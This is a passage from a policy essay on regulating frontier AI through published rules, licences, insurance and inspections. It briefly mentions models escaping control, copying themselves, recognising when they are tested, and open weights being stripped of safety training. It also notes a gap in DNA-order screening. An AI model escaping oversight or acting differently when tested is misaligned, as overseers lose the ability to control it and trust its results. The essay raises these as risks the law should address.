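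The voluntary system also burdens developers less than the obvious alternative. No company needs a charter to begin work, and most small developers will never deal with the NSA. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order signed, admitted that a secret benchmark lets officials favor some companies over others. They still preferred the order to having no settled process, which they thought would lead to panicked regulation after the first serious attack. The letter to Anthropic came less than three weeks after they published that warning.

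Kessler's department could defend the letter itself as a stopgap. Just Security notes that such letters to semiconductor exporters have often preceded public rules. If officials sincerely believed that a widely used model could help people break into computers, they had good reason not to wait for a public consultation.

This defence justifies less secrecy than the government has kept. Attackers gain little from knowing how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a developer can contest it. Rapid change justifies letting an agency revise its thresholds quickly, but the Commerce Department can already do that in public. Mayer Brown points to a holding category in the export control list, where the department could publish technical limits for every developer at once. The voluntary review is lighter than licensing only if a developer can refuse it without fear, and Kessler's testimony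 gave companies reason to doubt that they can.

### A public rule with secret tests

De Mooy proposes that the government publish which models it will review but keep the content of the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that required a licence, and kept its assessment methods secret.

The proposal might read this way in a statute: "Anyone who intends to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must give the agency access 30 days beforehand. The developer may then release it unless the agency has stated in writing that the model exceeded the limit on a test of an ability listed in the Schedule." The Schedule would name abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, but would not include the test questions. A developer would know before training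 whether the duty applied, could meet it by giving the agency access, and could release the model on the thirty-first day if the agency did nothing.

Court review is the hardest part, because a judge cannot apply a test without seeing it. American courts already read classified evidence in private. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its American wind farms was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. An AI developer could have the same right, and a judge could examine the secret test questions alone or with a lawyer cleared to see them.

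Officials could also cheat by changing a secret test after they had seen the model. To prevent this, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and the limit before each review, so that a judge could later confirm that neither had changed. A more ordinary problem is that a model can exceed the limit by chance. If the limit is 20 successes in 100 tasks, a model with a long-run success rate of 18 per cent will exceed it in about one review in four. The statute should therefore fix the number of tasks and provide for a second test.

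With those additions the proposal would pass the six questions, but it would still have the weaknesses of any rule written in advance. A small model that could do serious harm would escape review, as De Mooy accepts when she calls computation a screen rather than a definition of risk. Automatic release after 30 days, if applied to drugs, would have helped a drug like thalidomide reach the market.

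The rule would not have settled the dispute over Fable either. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the American government and other testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before its release. Officials learned of the Amazon finding afterwards. A complete statute would need a second rule on when the state may recall a model already in use. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of such findings. It scores how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A legislature could adopt a scale like this and fix the score that triggers a recall, though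 someone other than the developers should do the scoring.

### Whether the danger forced the method

The events of 2026 are poor evidence that governments facing a catastrophe have to rule by private instruction, because they cover one country in one year. Fear of AI-assisted hacking motivated three of the four actions, but other factors also influenced policy. One was rivalry with China, which Trump gave as his reason for postponing the executive order in May. Others were a quarrel with one company that began over military contracts and Trump's willingness to drop a policy after a telephone call. The events are even weaker evidence of what a government would do during a catastrophe, because none of the dangers had yet produced one.

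The American case counts against the claim that no general instrument was available. The Commerce Department could have published technical limits for all developers, and California and the European Union were already regulating the same companies by published rules. But federal officials had no statute on dangerous models. Just Security warned in June that without broader safety regulation the department might have no option except one-off private directives. On that view, the lack of a rule contributed at least as much as the danger did to the letter to Anthropic. The evidence that catastrophic risk forces this style of government would be stronger if a country's officials had a clear, workable statute and set it aside when a frightening model appeared.

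## Assembling a minimal rule-based regime

A clear, workable statute on dangerous models could be short. Eight provisions would cover most of what it needs, and nearly all of them have a precedent in an existing law or bill. Brevity matters because government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wants such rules to "be as simple as possible".

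### Eight provisions

In the drafts below, the Schedule is a published list of dangerous abilities with a maximum score for each. The test questions can stay secret.

| Provision | One-sentence draft | Reason for it | What keeps it a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | "No one may publish the weights of a model that exceeds a limit in the Schedule, let a model copy itself to other people's computers without permission, or start a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations that an AI system designed and no named person approved." | Courts could not repair the harm afterwards | The list is closed, and only the legislature can add to it |
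| Triggers | "The duty to obtain a licence begins at 10²⁶ training operations, and the duties to insure and report begin at $1 billion of spending on AI development in three years." | People must know beforehand whether the law covers them | Anyone can count both, and officials may raise the figures but not lower them |
| Licence | "The agency must license the release of a model within 30 days unless the model exceeds a limit in the Schedule in two tests, and may withdraw the licence only on the same ground." | Some harms are too large for any company to pay for | Officials cannot weigh the merits of a project |
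| Liability and insurance | "A developer must pay for harm done by a model that escapes its control or that it released unlawfully, and must insure or deposit the sum that the statutory formula gives." | The Schedule will miss some dangers | Every company uses the same formula and picks its own insurer |
| Incident reports | "A developer that loses control of a model, or whose weights someone steals, must tell the agency within 72 hours, even if nobody suffers harm." | Legislators cannot respond to dangers they never hear about | A report gives officials no power over the company's work |
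| Inspection | "With a warrant, inspectors may enter any site with more than 1,000 AI chips to check which training runs the chips are performing, and may use what they find for no other purpose." | Most breaches would happen on a developer's own servers | A neutral plan selects the sites, and customers' conversations are off limits |
| Court review | "Anyone whom the agency refuses, fines or inspects may go to a court, which must decide for itself within 21 days whether the agency kept to this statute." | Otherwise officials decide what the rules mean | The judge applies the text and does not defer to the agency |
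| Emergency | "A standing committee of the legislature may authorise the government to give companies orders about one named event for seven days, and may not renew them." | Some events will fit no rule | It is not a rule, so a fixed date ends it |

The emergency clause belongs in a separate statute, so that officials cannot hint at using it when they deal with a company over an ordinary licence.

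The closest existing bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so no official could extend the law to more companies. However, a compute threshold will probably have to fall as training becomes more efficient, and only Congress could lower it. The bill also requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if no one is harmed, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face that California's law did not cover. Its definition of a large developer shares the weakness of other revenue tests because it requires more than $50 million of revenue as well as $1 billion of spending over three years, whereas the draft above counts only spending.

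The liability clause is narrower than the proposals of Gabriel Weil and others. It leaves customers' misuse of a lawfully released model to the existing law of negligence. Ball gives the best argument for this limit in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Telephone companies do not have to compensate people defrauded by phone, and Ball thinks AI will become as basic to the economy. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, but because people use intelligence in everything they do, almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. But he accepts that a company should probably pay if its model escapes during testing and starts defrauding strangers.

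Inspectors should visit sites instead of monitoring chips remotely. One reason is Ball's warning that monitoring equipment built into every chip would create a security weakness, and at worst a back door through which the government could watch all AI computing. Any fingerprints of model weights that chips record should therefore stay on site until an inspector with a warrant collects them.

### What the statute leaves out

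The statute sets no target for total risk. The FRONTIER Act comes close to setting one, because it would have private verifiers judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $100 billion and extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the estimate used earlier. The model would pass if its chance of causing extinction were below 1 in 800,000. If its expected benefits were $1 trillion, the limit would be ten times higher, at 1 in 80,000.

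Nobody can measure either side of that comparison accurately, and a developer could improve its position by forecasting larger benefits. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. A cautious verifier would therefore recommend every correction it could think of.

Under the eight provisions, the agency must run the tests on time, publish the limits and defend its decisions in court. It has no duty to prevent catastrophes, which will look perverse after an accident, when voters ask who was responsible for safety. A separate office should look for dangers that the Schedule misses, but it should have no power over developers. The US National Transportation Safety Board already works this way in transport. It investigates air crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order an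 airline or a manufacturer to make them.

The regime also leaves out promoting a national AI industry. A licensing agency that also had to keep the country ahead of its rivals would have a reason to hurry one company's licence and delay another's. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until 1974. A government could still pay for AI research or buy chips through its ordinary budget.

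### Private regulators, registers and resilience

Several rival designs are as modest as this one but rely less on a government agency. In Ball's version, a legislature creates a commission that licenses several private standards bodies. A developer may choose one of these bodies to audit it every year against published standards. In return, the developer is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission has no broad power to make rules, but it can revoke a private body's licence. Every developer that relied on that body would then lose its protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

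Ball's scheme is compatible with civil association, as an orchestra is, because developers can join or leave. That changes if membership becomes compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier.

The main objection, raised in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. Ball relies on the threat of revocation to keep those organisations strict, but a government may hesitate to carry it out. In 2005 American prosecutors chose not to put the accounting firm KPMG on trial for selling illegal tax shelters, partly for fear of destroying one of only four large auditors. An industry with a handful of frontier developers might support even fewer verifiers.

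AI Frontiers would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they misjudge it. Insurers are not ready for this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, and that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. The draft statute therefore lets a developer deposit the money.

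Ball also has a political reason for wanting private bodies between the state and the developers. In his Hyperdimensional essay he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control, "but not too much control". Such interference may have a place in a rule-based regime, even though it seems to be what the regime should exclude. Officials with no settled role may look for informal power, as American officials did in 2026. Inspections and incident reports would give them regular work that did not include choosing a company's research. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a professional interest in the outcome.

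In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the law professor Gillian Hadfield starts with a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data each model used, which tests they had run and what they knew of its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally take a job. The register would also give the government an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using any model whose registration was suspended.

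The duty to register is an easy rule to follow. The off-switch is more troubling, because Hadfield would allow officials to use it when they detect "significant enough" risks. This makes it resemble a licence that officials may refuse at will. Allowing them to use it only on models that exceed the Schedule would fix this.

Hadfield also proposes a market in regulation, an idea that helped inspire Ball's scheme. The government would set outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Every AI company in the scheme would have to hire one of these regulators. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model gives a terrorist no more help than existing tools do. By July 2026, according to Lawfare, Google and the head of Google DeepMind had both endorsed a related idea, a single body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority,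 which supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight.

A market in regulation suits harms that happen often enough to be measured. Officials can compare the accident rate of driverless cars with that of human drivers and dismiss a private regulator if the cars it oversees do worse. But a private regulator of catastrophic risk might have a perfect record until it failed. Hadfield argues that the threat of losing its licence, and with it all its customers, would discourage a regulator from corruption, but she accepts that everything depends on the government's ability to supervise these firms. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that the government must always keep the authority to act when private assurance fails.

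In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mainly offers a way to judge rules. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which values stability and control. Postrel thought dynamist rules should let people act on their own knowledge and apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways. They should also allow lasting commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for people to set more specific rules of their own. Hayek would have agreed with nearly all of these principles.

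Toner thinks these principles favour transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits and open models, with some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. She admits she does not really have solutions. The main difficulty is that friction becomes a rule only when someone specifies how much is required and for which models. The ban on publishing the weights of models above a stated limit is one attempt to specify this.

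The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put less effort into controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They recommended resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from accidents and misuse. For example, email filters can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. This approach gives officials hardly any power over developers.

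Hadfield rejects the comparison with normal technology because she expects AI to disrupt the methods of regulation. A bigger problem is that resilience takes time and requires society to survive the first failure. In December 2026, governments were able to urge networks to replace vulnerable encryption because the two companies that had found the weaknesses warned them, which a hostile discoverer would not have done.

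### AI agents that obey the law

All these designs put duties on people and companies. It might also be possible to build obedience to the law into AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how to do this. One method is to design an agent to follow the laws that would bind a person in its place, so that an agent selling a product would not make fraudulent claims even if its user wanted it to. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and amend the law to impose duties on AI systems directly, making them subject to the same body of rules as people.

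An agent of this kind would fit civil association well, because it could work towards any goal its user chose, under conditions that applied to everybody. An agent designed to bring about the best result for humanity would be more like a manager, because it would have a reason to break any rule that stood in the way of that result.

An AI agent is only partly like a citizen. Oakeshott's citizens subscribe to laws while pursuing their own purposes, and they can disobey. An agent that could not disobey would be more like a car with a speed limiter. If it could disobey, the law would need a way to punish it, and a fine can't punish a system that owns nothing. Hadfield suggests registering agents as well as models, so that the state could bar a lawbreaking agent from the market by revoking its registration.

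Obedience would also be imperfect. An agent that carried out a million tasks a day and obeyed the law in 999 out of every 1,000 would still break it 1,000 times a day. Anyone with an open model's weights could train the obedience away. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", not a substitute for regulation. In his own article, Kolt adds that agents may come to write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it. They could then influence the rules that bind them.

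The best argument for law-following AI may concern governments more than companies. Elaine Scarry valued soldiers' power to refuse orders as a check on rulers. If AI replaced the soldiers, AI that refused unlawful orders would preserve part of that check, as long as the ruler could not retrain it.

### Three cases

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. The model used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the company needs a licence, and the agency has 30 days to test the model. If it exceeds the limit for hacking in two tests, the company may not release it. A single limit would also keep the model from people who repair software, so the Schedule should have a higher limit for customers who meet published security conditions. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, but under this provision any hospital or software firm that met the conditions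 would be eligible.

If someone found a way round a released model's safeguards, the agency could withdraw the licence after two more tests, but the model would stay on sale during the tests, which might take several days. The licence would also do nothing about an accident before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the agency might not hear of one until 72 hours after the company did. A model that used less computation than the licensing threshold would need no licence, however good it was at hacking.

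The 30-day deadline could also let a dangerous model go on sale if the agency had too few staff to finish its tests in time. Ball notes that the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls on AI chips has been short of money and has outdated computer systems, even though both parties support its work. Charging developers a fixed fee for each test would help the agency avoid similar shortages.

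A law can control open weights only at the point of publication. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Users can remove safety training for a few hundred dollars, so testers should retrain the model to remove it before they score the model. If the score exceeds the limit, publishing the weights is a crime, and a large company with staff and assets will probably obey.

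The same ban would apply to a small laboratory, but no official would test its model, and the laboratory might publish it without knowing what it could do. A foreign laboratory might be beyond the law's reach. Once a model was published, thousands of people could download the files within hours. The legislature's committee could authorise orders requiring websites to remove the files, which would slow the spread for a week but would not recall copies already downloaded. Even a lawsuit that bankrupted the developer would not cover the damage from a pandemic.

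After that, protection would depend on measures outside the statute, such as screening DNA orders. Ball, who worked on the American screening rules, described a gap in them to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. If suppliers screen only orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, a buyer can order pieces of 49 from several companies and join them.

The statute is weakest against a developer whose systems rapidly improve their successors. Ball estimated in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that, even on a cautious view, automated research might bring noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. The list of prohibited acts would bar developers from starting any large training run designed by an AI system until a named person had approved it. Inspectors could check within weeks whether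 the runs matched the approvals.

A developer that used its models only internally would never have to apply for a licence. The person responsible might approve a design that no human could understand. Progress might also come from thousands of small experiments, none large enough to need approval. If a change to the Schedule took six months, the developer could produce three to six new generations of models before a new test applied.

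It would help if the statute also required developers to run the Schedule's tests on each model before using it to design a successor, and to stop if the model exceeded a limit. Every developer could comply, and the duty would apply long before release. But it would still depend on the tests, and Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The emergency clause might not help at all, because a steady acceleration would involve no single event for the committee to name.

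In February, Ball opposed binding standards for such research because he doubted officials could write good ones. He wanted independent experts to verify that companies kept their own published promises, much as auditors check company accounts. Verification would expose a company that lied about its precautions, but it would help less if a company kept every promise and still lost control.

### The risk that remains

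A catastrophe would still be possible under this statute, and nobody can say how likely. It might come from a model too small to need a licence, a laboratory abroad, a danger missing from the Schedule, or research that moved faster than the tests.

Ball told Wiblin that people in government know they have no complete solutions, only "a series of 95% solutions". Suppose ten people a year try to make a pandemic virus with a model's help, and three independent safeguards each stop 95 per cent of attempts. One attempt in 8,000 would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a century would be about 12 per cent. If every trick that defeated one safeguard also defeated the other two, one attempt in 20 would succeed, and the first success would probably come within two years.

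A defender of civil association has to accept some risk of this kind, but no particular amount of it. The legislature can forbid more acts and tighten the limits in the Schedule and still have a body of rules. It cannot promise to continue until the risk can be reduced no further. Ball gives a practical reason for stopping earlier. He told Wiblin that trying to be sure of stopping a malicious developer causes "massive government intrusion into private life".

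Toner adds that many dangerous inventions are probably dark grey balls in Bostrom's urn, not black ones. The harm they do depends on the society that receives them, so a state that treated them all as black would give up freedom unnecessarily. But if a truly black ball exists, she thinks humanity is probably doomed.

General rules remain an option for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and that a free legal order is worth little if everyone living under it dies within ten years. *Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes keeping a "Gate" closed to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while companies continue to build other kinds of AI. A legislature could add this prohibition to the list of prohibited acts if it could define those three qualities better than the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence. The prohibition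 would conflict with civil association later, if computing became so cheap that the state had to watch ordinary people to enforce it.

At that point, much of the disagreement would be about the probability of extinction. Suppose central direction would halve the risk of extinction but make a surviving future 5 per cent less valuable, the loss MacAskill and Assadi imagined under an authoritarian world government. Direction would have the higher expected value only if the risk under general rules were above about 9.5 per cent. It would therefore be the better choice at Tegmark's estimate of over 90 per cent, but not at Ball's of 0.01 per cent.

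Oakeshott would have rejected this calculation because it treats citizens' standing as one more quantity to trade off. But rejecting it does not reduce the danger, and anyone who accepts Tegmark's estimate has a serious case for temporarily suspending the civil state, as countries do in war. They should defend central direction openly as a mobilisation and name an end date. That date would be hard to choose, because the danger would last as long as people knew how to build the systems.
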